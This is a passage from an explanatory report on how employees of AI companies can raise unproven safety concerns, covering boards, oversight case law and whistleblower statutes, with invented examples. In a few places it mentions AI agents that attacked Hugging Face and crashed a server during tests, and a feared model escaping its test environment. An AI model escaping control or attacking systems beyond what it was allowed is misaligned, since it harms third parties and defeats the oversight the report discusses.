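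This is good evidence against the idea that whistleblowers are eager to go to outsiders. But it can't show how often internal reporting works, because an employee whose company fixes the problem usually has no reason to go to the SEC. Suppose 1,000 people report sound concerns internally, their companies resolve 900 of them, and the other 100 people go to the SEC and win awards. If 33 people who never reported internally also win awards, about 75% of award winners reported internally first. Now suppose the companies resolve only 100 of the 1,000 concerns, and the other 900 people win SEC awards, as do 300 who never reported internally. The share is again 75%, even though companies resolved 90% of the concerns reported internally in the first case and only 10% in the second.

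AIWI also reports that 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC documented involved people who had first reported internally, and the National Whistleblower Center recommends caution with internal channels for this reason. The figure covers only retaliation cases, so it doesn't measure how often people who report internally suffer retaliation.

*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, 2020) compares American public companies by the number of internal reports they received, using records from NAVEX, the firm whose software Anthropic uses. Companies with more reports went on to face fewer lawsuits and pay less in government fines and settlements. A rise in reports may therefore show that the reporting channel is working well rather than that the company is in trouble, and an absence of reports offers little reassurance.

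The study can't establish that the reports themselves prevented lawsuits. Managers whom employees trust may receive more reports and also break fewer rules, in which case buying a hotline would achieve little for a company with bad managers. Fines and lawsuits are also an incomplete measure of harm, particularly in AI, where a dangerous decision may break no law. The study compared whole companies, so it provides little evidence about what happens to the person who makes a report. Its results are somewhat at odds with the laboratory experiment by Mechtenberg and colleagues, in which more reports made investigators less willing to investigate. However, those investigators couldn't ask the person reporting for more evidence, as a company can.

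There is even less evidence about AI companies. AIWI says it has evidence that many employees in the industry don't know, understand or trust their company's whistleblowing policy. Journalists hear mostly about warnings that failed, because successful ones usually leave nothing to report. Companies could correct this by publishing how many concerns they receive, how many they act on, how long they take, and how many of the people who raised them later say they suffered for it. Anthropic has informally shared some information about the use of its reporting channel in a review with METR, but according to AIWI, no leading AI company had published regular figures by the end of 2025.

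## Taking an unproven concern to the board

Suppose 15 June passes, Compliance can't get an answer from the product team either, and the head of safety tells Ines that the comparison will have to wait until autumn. Only the executives and the board of directors can now overrule that decision. Directors can order the comparison, hold back the next release or replace the chief executive, but they know less about the update than almost anyone Ines has spoken to.

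### How information reaches directors

Non-executive directors usually have other jobs. They meet a handful of times a year and prepare by reading papers that management wrote. The chief executive has a large say in the agenda, lawyers review the papers, and the executive responsible for a product normally presents it. Any of these people can shorten an engineer's concern, soften it or leave it out, often for the good reason that the board has only four hours to cover thirty items.

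If a concern has to pass through four people to reach the board, and each of them passes on four in five serious concerns, directors will hear only about 41% of them. Also sending each concern through a second route of the same length, with none of the same people, would raise this to about 65%. Cutting the first route to two people instead would raise it to 64%.

An employee who sees signs of harm would be unwise to assume that the board already knows. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, describes the weeks before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a test, but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company resumed the tests on 7 July. Nothing public shows whether the directors responsible for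 safety heard about any of this at the time.

### Which directors staff can reach

American law has long required one route from employees to directors, for complaints about accounting. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the audit committee of a listed company must have a procedure for receiving, keeping and dealing with complaints about accounting, internal accounting controls and auditing. Employees must be able to raise concerns about questionable accounting or auditing confidentially and anonymously. The rule covers Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft. It also covers SpaceX, which owns xAI and went public in June 2026, and Anthropic, which The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) calls the first frontier AI company to go public. Many companies run a single hotline for every kind of complaint, so a safety concern may come in through the same hotline,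 but this rule does not require the committee to look at it.

OpenAI isn't publicly listed, but it has an audit committee. OpenAI (2024) described a process for escalating certain categories of misconduct report directly to the committee. In its January 2026 policy, OpenAI says only that it "may" notify the committee, depending on how serious the allegations are.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is closer to what Ines would want. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, the committee belongs to the nonprofit that controls the business, has an effective right of approval over the business's safety and security decisions, and can halt a release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, does not sit on the board of the business but can attend that board's meetings and see its safety information. According to Not For Private Gain,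 Kolter testified that the committee had twice formally requested a delay, that its requests for more data had held up other models, and that nobody had pushed back.

The same group found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff. In September 2026, all the other directors of the nonprofit also sat on the board of the business. Employees can reach the committee only through Compliance.

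The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board has two members, Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Anthropic says its legal form lets directors weigh the public interest but doesn't make them answerable to the public, so it designed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to supply that accountability. The trustees can elect and remove most of the directors but can't directly dismiss the chief executive, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reads the company's prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust, and he doubts that the Trust is an AI safety body.

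| Body | What it can do | Documented route for staff |
|---|---|---|
| Audit committee of a listed company | Oversee the accounts and the auditors | Yes, by law, but only for accounting and auditing |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Require safeguards or halt a release | Indirect, through Compliance |
| Anthropic's board | Pause development or a release | Partial. A complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer goes to the president, who is also a director |
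| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elect and remove most directors | None that Anthropic appears to have published |

In March 2026, Anthropic announced more ways to report a breach of its scaling policy and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a breach. SB 53 requires the largest developers to send their directors a quarterly summary of the reports the law covers.

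Company law doesn't stop Ines from writing to a director. If she does, her memo needs a new first page, because directors can't evaluate conversation logs and shouldn't try. That page should state the decision she wants from them ("order the comparison by 31 July"), how much work the comparison would take, who declined to run it, and their stated reason. She should tell the head of safety what she is doing unless she has reason to fear the reaction.

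### Directors don't have to wait for proof

Company law doesn't bar a board from acting on a suspicion, though a manager may tell Ines that it does. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations. Under the business judgment rule, Delaware courts presume that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that they were serving the company. Unless a shareholder rebuts that presumption, the court won't ask whether the decision was right.

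Suppose Ines's board reads her memo, questions the product team and pauses the update for three weeks. If the update turns out to be harmless, the rule protects the directors from shareholders who want the lost revenue back. It also protects an informed decision to leave the update in place, even if people are hurt later. Directors who never considered the question are not protected, and those who decide without informing themselves are at risk. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held directors liable for approving the sale of their company at a two-hour meeting without having read the agreement.

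The companies have gone further in their own documents. The California Attorney General's agreement allows OpenAI's safety committee to halt a release even if the company's risk thresholds would permit it. On safety and security issues, directors of the business may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic states that it may pause development whenever it thinks that appropriate, even if its scaling policy doesn't require it.

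German and British law don't demand proof either. German law protects managers who could reasonably assume they were acting on adequate information and for the good of the company. It also requires the management boards of stock corporations to set up a system for detecting threats to the company's survival early. British directors must use reasonable care, skill and diligence, a duty with no fixed threshold of evidence.

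#### The duty to have a reporting system and to heed red flags

While the business judgment rule protects decisions, another line of Delaware cases deals with directors who never learn there is anything to decide. It began with *Caremark* (1996), about a healthcare company that had paid some $250 million over allegations that it rewarded doctors for referring patients. The judge, William Allen, approved a settlement because the claims against the directors were weak, but he wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure the company has a reasonable system for bringing them information. The Delaware Supreme Court later said that directors breach this duty if they make no attempt to set up such a system, or if they set one up and then consciously fail to oversee it, for example by ignoring red flags.

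*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) gave the first part of the duty some force. Blue Bell Creameries made little besides ice cream. Its managers had received repeated reports of contamination before a listeria outbreak in 2015 killed three people. According to the complaint, the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time for discussing it, and no rule that managers had to bring such reports to directors. Blue Bell pointed out that it had safety manuals and government inspections. The Delaware Supreme Court still let the suit go ahead, because the directors themselves had to make an effort to monitor the risk that mattered most to the business. An AI company whose board never discusses how its models affect users seems to be in a similar position.

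The Boeing decision (2021) concerned two crashes of the 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. The shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that the directors treated the first crash largely as a public relations problem. The Delaware Court of Chancery counted that crash as a red flag, although investigators were still working out its causes when the second one happened. A warning can therefore require directors' attention before anyone has proved what is wrong.

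In the McDonald's litigation (2023), shareholders sued over the company's handling of sexual harassment. The court first ruled that corporate officers, like directors, have a duty of oversight and must report red flags in their own area upwards. If Ines's head of safety counts as an officer, suppressing Ines's memo in bad faith could breach that duty. Weeks later, the court dismissed the claims against the directors. They had known about the harassment but had responded with new policies, training and outside consultants, and the law did not require that response to work.

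#### Why these suits rarely succeed

Allen himself called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law". Shareholders have to show bad faith, meaning that directors knew they were failing in their duty. Carelessness isn't enough, since Delaware lets companies exempt directors from paying damages for it, and large companies generally do. Before shareholders can demand emails and testimony, they must also persuade a judge that the board can't fairly decide for itself whether to sue. Directors will usually win if the board had a committee and kept an agenda and some minutes.

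Delaware courts also treat breaking the law differently from taking a business risk. After hackers planted malicious code in software made by SolarWinds, shareholders complained that the responsible committee had not reported to the board on cybersecurity for more than two years. The Court of Chancery dismissed the case in 2022 because the shareholders hadn't shown that the directors acted in bad faith or allowed the company to break the law, even though the oversight looked poor.

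This limits what the duty can do about dangers that no law covers, though the law now covers more dangers than it used to. SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to violate its own published framework. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes another new Californian law, SB 1119, which requires operators of companion chatbots to maintain crisis protocols. If Ines's chatbot falls within the legal definition, her concern is partly about compliance, and ignoring it would be much riskier for directors.

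Even a successful suit comes after the harm, and any money goes to the company. Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to Boeing, not to the families of the dead. The possibility of a suit is still of modest practical use to Ines, because directors who have a dated memo in their papers can't later claim that nobody raised the problem, and their lawyers will warn them of this.

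### The removal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit board removed Sam Altman as chief executive. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", without giving examples. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Within five days OpenAI had agreed to bring Altman back under a mostly new board.

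Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist and one of the four, had supplied much of the evidence. In a 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever described a 52-page memo he had written at the independent directors' request, in which he alleged that Altman consistently lied and set executives against one another. He sent it as a disappearing email because he feared leaks, and kept it from Altman because he feared Altman would find a way to shut the matter down. Many of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever had not checked some of the claims with the people they were about, and told the lawyers he had learned from the experience how important first-hand knowledge is.

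People still disagree about several important facts:

- **Whether Altman misled the board.** Sutskever's memo and Helen Toner, another of the four directors, say so. No published investigation has gone through the alleged examples one by one.
- **Whether safety was a reason.** Toner said in 2024 that Altman had several times given directors inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the affair for the new board, concluded that the removal did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances.
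- **Whether the evidence justified removal.** WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require removal.

WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, but OpenAI published only a summary, in March 2024. The directors who oversaw the review had joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back, which is a reason to want the full findings. Toner's account is compatible with much of the summary, since directors can lose trust in someone who misdescribes safety processes even if they have not found a dangerous product.

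The summary's criticism of the procedure is harder to dispute. The directors had acted quickly, without warning the people whose support they needed, without a full inquiry, and without letting Altman answer. The law allowed them to do this without proving anything in public. But they also needed employees and investors to go along with the decision, and they had given them no evidence to consider. An investigation might have leaked, as Sutskever feared, but it might also have produced findings the board could publish, or shown that some of the memo was wrong.

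### A graded response for directors

A board has many options between ignoring a warning and taking the most drastic step available. It can start with measures that are easy to undo and move to ones that are harder to undo as the evidence gets stronger.

| Evidence | What directors should do | What that means for Ines's update |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | Preserve the data and have someone outside the product team investigate by a set date | Keep the logs from the release period and run the comparison within two weeks |
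| Reasonable belief, after checking the innocent explanations | Restrict the product or delay the next release | Restore the old version for flagged accounts and hold back the next version of the memory feature |
| More likely than not, or less if the harm would be irreversible | Withdraw the product until someone shows that it is safe enough | Take the new memory and tone away from all 10 million users |

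Ines has already ruled out growth and the detector, so her directors can take the first two steps at their next meeting. At her estimate of 24%, the threshold formula favours a pause over doing nothing, but it also favours waiting up to about six weeks if somebody is running the comparison. Restoring the old version for flagged accounts prevents about two-thirds of the expected harm in her example, so less harm is likely during that wait.

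The board should decide at the same meeting what happens if the comparison doesn't arrive, because without a deadline the company can keep saying it is investigating while doing nothing. The board's resolution could order a pause for everyone after six weeks unless the directors have seen the result. That would give the product team a strong reason to produce the data.

When the comparison arrives, the directors can judge it by the conditions Ines set in her memo. If the result meets her condition for dropping the concern, they should lift the restrictions, explain the result to her and thank her. If it meets her condition for a pause, they should pause the update for everyone. If it falls in between, they should get a larger sample and keep the restrictions in place.

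There are good arguments for a slower response. Keeping logs of mental health crises for longer creates a privacy risk, so the board should limit who can open them. Restricting the new version also takes something away from users who find it comforting. And if directors restrict a product every time somebody is worried, the teams that build it will learn to hide their worries from the board. The first step should therefore require very little evidence and cause very little disruption.

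A chatbot company can withdraw an update, but a company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can't get them back from everyone who has downloaded them. Because publishing weights can't be reversed, directors should require most of the evidence before release, and a reasonable belief in a severe danger is enough for a delay.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's security memo

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in June 2024, he said he had written an internal memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its models or its most important algorithms. Colleagues and some of the company's leaders saw it first. After a serious security incident some weeks later, he sent it to a couple of board members. By his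 account, they pressed the executives about security, and he received a formal warning for going to the board.

OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024, reportedly for leaking. He acknowledges sharing a document with three outside researchers. Almost everything else about the dismissal is in dispute:

| Question | Aschenbrenner | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Did the memo lead to his dismissal? | Yes. The company told him that the memo was why he was being fired and not just warned | No. Raising these concerns "did not lead to his separation" |
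| Was the document he shared confidential? | No. It was a brainstorming paper on safety from which he had removed anything sensitive, and sharing such papers was normal | Yes, by his account. The company pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028 |
| Was security as bad as he said? | Yes, and the incident after his memo confirmed it | No. It had dealt with a 2023 incident and told the board before he joined |

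The last row may involve two different incidents, since he describes one that happened while he worked there. Neither side has published the memo or the dismissal papers. Both accounts of the dismissal could be partly true, because a company can have a real complaint about a document and pursue it harder against an employee who has embarrassed its executives.

If his account is right, the directors reacted much as they should have. When he warned them about a theft that nobody had proved, they asked the executives about it. But he was left exposed because no procedure entitled him to write to them. OpenAI's current policy forbids retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith, which probably covers a memo to a director, but it doesn't list directors as a channel for raising concerns.

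### How a nuclear regulator handles dissent

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American nuclear plants, gives its staff a formal way to dispute its technical decisions. The Differing Professional Opinion process is for disagreements among competent people, so nobody has to accuse anyone of misconduct. It works like this:

1. The employee first discusses the disagreement with a supervisor.
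2. If that doesn't settle it, the employee submits a written opinion, setting out the agency's position, the employee's own position, and what could happen if the agency doesn't change course.
3. A programme manager checks that the submission is complete and within the scope of the process.
4. The head of the responsible office appoints a panel, normally of three people who took no part in the decision. The employee can suggest names for one of the places.
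5. The panel interviews the employee, puts the concerns in writing, investigates them and sends its recommendations to the head of the office.
6. The head of the office makes a decision and explains it in writing.
7. The employee can appeal to a more senior official, usually the agency's Executive Director for Operations.
8. When the case ends, the employee can ask the agency to publish the file, minus any sensitive material.

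In 2013 Michael Peck, who had been the senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used the process to argue that nearby faults could shake the plant harder than its licence allowed for. He wanted the plant shut until its owner showed that the equipment could withstand the shaking. A panel disagreed with him, and the agency rejected his appeal in 2014. Still, he got a reasoned answer from people who had not made the original decision, and outsiders can read the arguments on both sides.

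The NRC did less well with Joram Hopenfeld, one of its engineers, who waited about a decade for an answer to his objections. In the early 1990s he objected to rules that let plants keep running with cracked tubes in their steam generators. In 2000, the year a tube failed at the Indian Point plant near New York, the agency asked its advisory committee of reactor experts to examine his objections. The committee reported in 2001 that plants could keep using the rules, but that several of his technical points deserved more work.

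Two cases are too few to show how often the process improves a decision. Counting successful dissents wouldn't show this either, because some dissenters are wrong. NRC employees who used the agency's dissent procedures have reported damage to their careers, so people can still be afraid to use a well-designed procedure.

An AI company could still copy most of this procedure. Ines could nominate a clinician to a panel of three, get a written decision and appeal to the board's safety committee. OpenAI's policy offers none of these. The panel would have to report within weeks, because the update stays in use during the review. A private company would find it harder to publish the file, but it could at least give the file to every director.

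### Outside reviewers and the September 2026 accord

An outside reviewer can bring a concern to the board without going through managers. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, say that directors, among others, can't easily tell whether staff follow the company's safety framework. They cite research suggesting that employees sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they had kept from senior management. They also warn that employees may censor themselves in front of a reviewer, so it matters a lot whether staff can speak without a manager or company lawyer in the room.

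Reviews take up staff time, and a wrong result can damage a reputation or falsely reassure people. Reviews can also lead to leaks. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents involving third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They suggest vetting reviewers, logging which files they open and limiting what each can see. These precautions seem workable, since banks and cloud companies already let outsiders review their security.

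The bigger limitation for someone like Ines is that a compliance review checks only whether a company follows its framework. Homewood and colleagues distinguish this from judging whether the framework is good enough. A company could pass every review while the update kept hurting people, because its framework covers catastrophes and doesn't mention chatbots that deepen delusions.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord that promises four layers of control. According to The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*, each company should monitor its models with internal controls and have an internal team check that the controls work. An independent external auditor should then assess them, and an independent board committee should oversee the auditors' reports and make sure the company fixes the problems.

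The accord is voluntary, with no penalties, no standards for who counts as independent, and no duty to publish what the auditors find. The National Law Review also notes that the accord doesn't specify what the committee must do about a serious problem. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reports that the companies were already doing some of these things or had promised to. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing".

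The companies have since agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and they aim to have the board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report of 4 December in The Jerusalem Post. California may supply some of the missing standards. Lau and colleagues report that two laws signed in September create state systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors.

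The accord says auditors' findings should reach directors, which could help an employee with an unproven concern. But none of its four layers is a channel for staff, and the controls it names cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems. A company chooses and pays its own auditor, who may hesitate to look for trouble outside that list. The board committees can correct some of this at their first meetings by asking how many employees the auditor interviewed alone, what those employees were worried about, and whether management edited the report before the directors saw it.

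## What the law protects if the concern may be wrong

If managers and directors all turn Ines away, one of them may also decide to fire her. In most of the United States, a company can dismiss an employee for any reason that no law forbids. Ines therefore needs at least one statute that makes her memo a protected disclosure, meaning a report that her employer cannot legally punish her for making.

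An employee doesn't need proof, because almost every law that might help her protects a reasonable belief, even one that turns out to be wrong. The bigger gaps are in which dangers the laws cover, which people they protect and whom those people may tell. The reasonable-belief standard also helps less if the danger must be "likely", "specific" or "catastrophic", because she then needs some evidence of that too.

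Marek, a second invented employee, fears one large accident rather than the many separate harms to individuals that Ines fears. He maintains the closed environments where a big AI developer tests how well its new models can hack. He discovers that alerts from overnight tests go to a mailbox that nobody opens until morning, and he thinks a model could escape one night and attack other companies' systems. No model has escaped, and he can't say how likely an escape is. His manager tells him that the release schedule leaves no room for a night shift. The two OpenAI employees who emailed executives before the attack on Hugging Face were in much the same position.

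### What makes a belief reasonable

American courts generally ask whether the employee really believed the concern and whether that belief was reasonable given what the employee knew at the time.

In *Green v. Ralee Engineering* (1998), an inspector said his employer had fired him for objecting to its shipments of aircraft parts that had failed inspection. The California Supreme Court ruled that he did not have to prove the company had broken the law. It was enough that he had reported "reasonably based suspicions".

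Training can also count against an employee. In *Korashi* (2011), a case about a surgeon, a British appeal tribunal reasoned that a specialist's belief has to be reasonable for someone with specialist knowledge. A receptionist who heard about the unread mailbox might reasonably assume that nobody was watching the tests. Marek would know that a separate security team sometimes watches the same alerts, so he should ask that team before he writes.

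### California

Two California laws are relevant. SB 53 protects only some employees, but it covers reports of some dangers that break no law. The state's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects every employee, but only for reports of lawbreaking.

Under FindLaw's text of SB 53, the employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk. Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* defines that risk as "foreseeable and material", which does not mean more likely than not. It must also involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack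 or a serious crime such as murder or theft, or evading its developer's or user's control.

The harm Marek fears is of the right kind, but it may be too small to qualify. An escaped model that took one company's servers offline for a week would probably fall short of the law's threshold, while one that shut down a region's hospitals might reach it. Marek has no good way of knowing which to expect. The Institute for Law & AI points out that, as the law is worded, a risk of 49 deaths seems too small to count, and that a cyberattack directed by a human falls outside the definition, however large. SB 53 also doesn't protect a warning about a possible critical safety incident, the law's term for certain serious accidents, if the feared harm is below the catastrophic level.

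Like the internal channel for catastrophic risks, this part of the law covers only employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents. Marek probably qualifies, because part of his job is to stop models getting out. A broad reading could include most information security staff, while a narrow one could include only part of the safety team. Contractors don't qualify, although AI companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that early drafts of the law included them.

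Under SB 53, a covered employee may tell the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a supervisor, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or fix the problem. The Institute doubts that "federal authority" includes members of Congress. The law does not protect going to the public, even when the danger is imminent.

Section 1102.5 also requires reasonable cause to believe, according to the official summary of existing law that CalMatters reproduces, but the belief must be that somebody broke a law or regulation. An employee can report to a government agency, a supervisor or a colleague with authority to investigate. The California Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that the law protects a report even if the recipient already knew about the problem. Marek's manager therefore can't defeat his claim by saying that three other engineers had already complained about the mailbox.

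SB 53 made section 1102.5 much more useful to AI workers by adding violations they can report. A large developer now breaks California law if it makes a materially misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risks, fails to follow its published safety framework, or doesn't report a critical safety incident within 15 days. The deadline is 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Any employee can report these violations, including someone in billing.

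Marek's protection may therefore depend heavily on the wording of one sentence in the company's framework. If the company promised there that staff would monitor hazardous tests continuously, the unread mailbox looks like a violation, and he doesn't have to estimate how many people an escape might hurt. If it promised only "appropriate" monitoring, it can argue that checking every morning is appropriate. He should read the framework before he writes his memo.

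Ines is worse off, because her company's framework almost certainly doesn't mention delusions. She would need a reason to think the company had broken some other law, such as California's new rule requiring companion chatbots to have crisis protocols.

Lawyers disagree about what an employee can recover under SB 53. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026), written by two whistleblower lawyers, argues that the law does not explicitly let people recover lost income or compensation for distress. The Institute reads the law as entitling them to damages. The section mentions legal fees and court orders, and says its remedies are in addition to those in other state laws. An employee who can describe the same problem as both a catastrophic danger and a broken rule has good reason to do so, because section 1102.5 gives a more settled basis for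 a claim.

### New York and Illinois

New York law once did not protect workers who reported a suspected violation on reasonable belief alone. In *Bordell v. General Electric* (1996), a worker at a nuclear laboratory had reported that colleagues might have received too much radiation. The state's highest court ruled against him because he could not show that the company had actually broken a law.

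Since an amendment took effect in January 2022, Section 740 of New York's Labor Law has protected a worker who reasonably believes either that the employer's conduct breaks a law or that it poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The law covers former employees and many individual contractors, and it does not require the danger to threaten a minimum number of deaths.

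Marek's memo to his manager would very likely qualify in New York, and so would Ines's. Before going to a public body, such as an agency or a legislator, they would have to make a good-faith effort to tell the employer, which both have already done. The law doesn't require this step in some circumstances, including when an employee reasonably fears an imminent and serious danger or the destruction of evidence.

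Starting in January 2027, New York's RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier models, will require large developers to publish safety rules and report incidents. The act has no whistleblower section, but a worker who reasonably believes that a developer has breached these duties can report it under section 740.

Sayidali and colleagues describe New York as the exception among states that mostly protect only reports of broken laws, but Illinois is another exception. Illinois also has a frontier safety law, but workers can already rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act, which since January 2025 has covered substantial and specific dangers to employees or the public. The Act requires only a good-faith belief, probably the easiest standard for an employee to meet in any of these laws. It also lists board members among the people an employee may tell.

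So if two engineers at the same company sent the same memo, the one in the New York office would have better protection than the one in San Francisco. Most large American AI developers have their headquarters in or near San Francisco.

### What a stock-market listing changes

Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which also requires the audit committee's complaints procedure, protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, a breach of SEC rules, or a breach of federal law on fraud against shareholders. They may report to a supervisor, a colleague with authority to investigate, a federal agency, or a member of Congress. The Labor Department's review board has held that the protection also covers reports of a violation that is about to happen.

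The section applies to companies with publicly traded securities and to subsidiaries included in their consolidated accounts. It therefore protects staff at Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Since the 2026 listings, it has also protected staff at xAI and Anthropic. It generally does not protect staff at OpenAI.

Section 806 is useful for safety concerns when the danger makes something the company told investors untrue. Suppose Marek's employer is listed and its annual report describes round-the-clock monitoring of dangerous tests, but Marek knows that nobody reads the overnight alerts. He can reasonably believe that the statement misleads shareholders, particularly since the Hugging Face attack led California to sue OpenAI. If the company says only that AI development "involves risks" in its annual report, he has little to report. The law protects investors from deception, so employees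 have nothing to report under section 806 when a company honestly discloses a dangerous practice to its shareholders.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offers more money, including double back pay, and it isn't limited to listed companies. An OpenAI employee who believes the company has misled its private investors could use it, but only if they have already reported to the SEC.

In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Dodd-Frank's protection against retaliation does not cover employees who report only inside their company. Paul Somers, a vice president at a company that owns data centres, told senior managers that he suspected violations of securities law, and the company fired him before he had told the SEC. He sued under Dodd-Frank, and the SEC's rules at the time supported his claim. The court ruled against him because Congress had defined a whistleblower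 in the statute as someone who provides information to the SEC. Sarbanes-Oxley does protect internal reports, but Somers had missed its 180-day deadline for filing a complaint.

The decision seems right on the wording of the law. Unfortunately, it gives employees a reason to write to a regulator before their company has had a chance to fix the problem, while most companies want to hear about it first. An employee with a possible securities concern can report it to both the company and the SEC, and should keep a copy of what they sent the SEC and a record of the date.

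### The European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 required member states to protect people who have "reasonable grounds to believe" that their information is true when they report it. The Directive's preamble extends this protection to people who make an honest mistake and to people who have reasonable concerns but no positive evidence, but not to people who report unsubstantiated rumours. A person's motive for reporting doesn't affect whether they are protected. Member states must have penalties for people who knowingly make false reports.

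The Directive also covers more people than any of the American laws. It protects employees, contractors, trainees, shareholders, directors, former staff and job applicants, as well as colleagues and relatives who might suffer for someone else's report. Someone making a report can write to a competent authority without trying the company first. They need to fall under a member state's law, so Marek could use the Directive from an office in Dublin or Paris but probably not from San Francisco.

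The EU Whistleblower Directive covers only reports about breaches of EU law in certain fields, including product safety, consumer protection, data protection and network security. A breach that has not happened yet must be "very likely" to occur. Since 2 August 2026 the Directive has also applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act, under Article 87 of that Act. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to delay parts of the AI Act dealt mainly with the rules for high-risk uses and did not change Article 87. Delays to other articles still matter to whistleblowers, because a company can't breach a duty that does not yet apply.

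The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks from developing the model, and to keep the model secure. Marek could reasonably think that an unread mailbox breaches these duties. But the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and his employer would say that this covers its overnight tests. He could answer that the tests are part of managing the risks of a model the company is about to sell in Europe, or that the company already sells an earlier version with the same weakness. No court has decided between these arguments, but he has a decent claim to protection because he only needs reasonable grounds to believe that the matter falls within the law.

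Ines could argue that a chatbot breaches consumer or product-safety rules if it deepens delusions. The strength of that argument depends on what the company knew and what it told users.

### The United Kingdom

British law fits Ines better. The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects a worker who reasonably believes that she is acting in the public interest and that her information tends to show one of several listed problems. One is that "the health or safety of any individual" has been, is being or is likely to be endangered. This doesn't require anyone to have broken a law, and danger to one person is enough.

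The leading case on mistaken belief is *Babula v Waltham Forest College* (2007). Students told Babula, a lecturer at the college, that his predecessor had separated Muslim students from the rest of the class and told them he wished for an attack in London like that of 11 September. Babula reported this to the college and then to the authorities, believing that the man had committed a crime by stirring up hatred. The college argued that stirring up religious hatred was not yet a crime in England, so there was no offence to report.

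The Court of Appeal ruled for Babula, holding that a worker can be wrong about both the facts and the law and still hold a reasonable belief. The judges thought that expecting employees to know the details of criminal law before reporting something would defeat the purpose of the statute. This matters a great deal for AI workers, because even lawyers can't be sure what many of the new rules mean.

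The word "likely" still applies after *Babula*. In *Kraus v Penna* (2003), an appeal tribunal read it as "probable or more probable than not". The Court of Appeal later overruled another part of *Kraus*, but not this reading. Ines puts the probability that the update hurts people at 24%, which looks like a problem because "more probable than not" means above 50%.

Ines has a good answer, because the statute refers to danger rather than harm. A company that gives people a drug with a one-in-four chance of being toxic endangers all of them, even if the drug turns out to be safe. By the same reasoning, she can believe the update probably endangers users without believing it has probably injured them. A tribunal might not accept this argument, so she should write that users "are at risk" and explain why. This is also more accurate than writing that the update is making them ill.

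British tribunals also expect a disclosure to contain information, not just an accusation. In *Cavendish Munro v Geduld* (2009), an appeal tribunal explained that "The wards have not been cleaned for the past two weeks" conveys information, while telling hospital managers that they are not complying with health and safety rules is only an allegation. Later judges warned against treating the two as strict opposites, but Marek would still be much better off reporting that "nobody has opened the alert mailbox between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. since March" than that "our monitoring is irresponsible".

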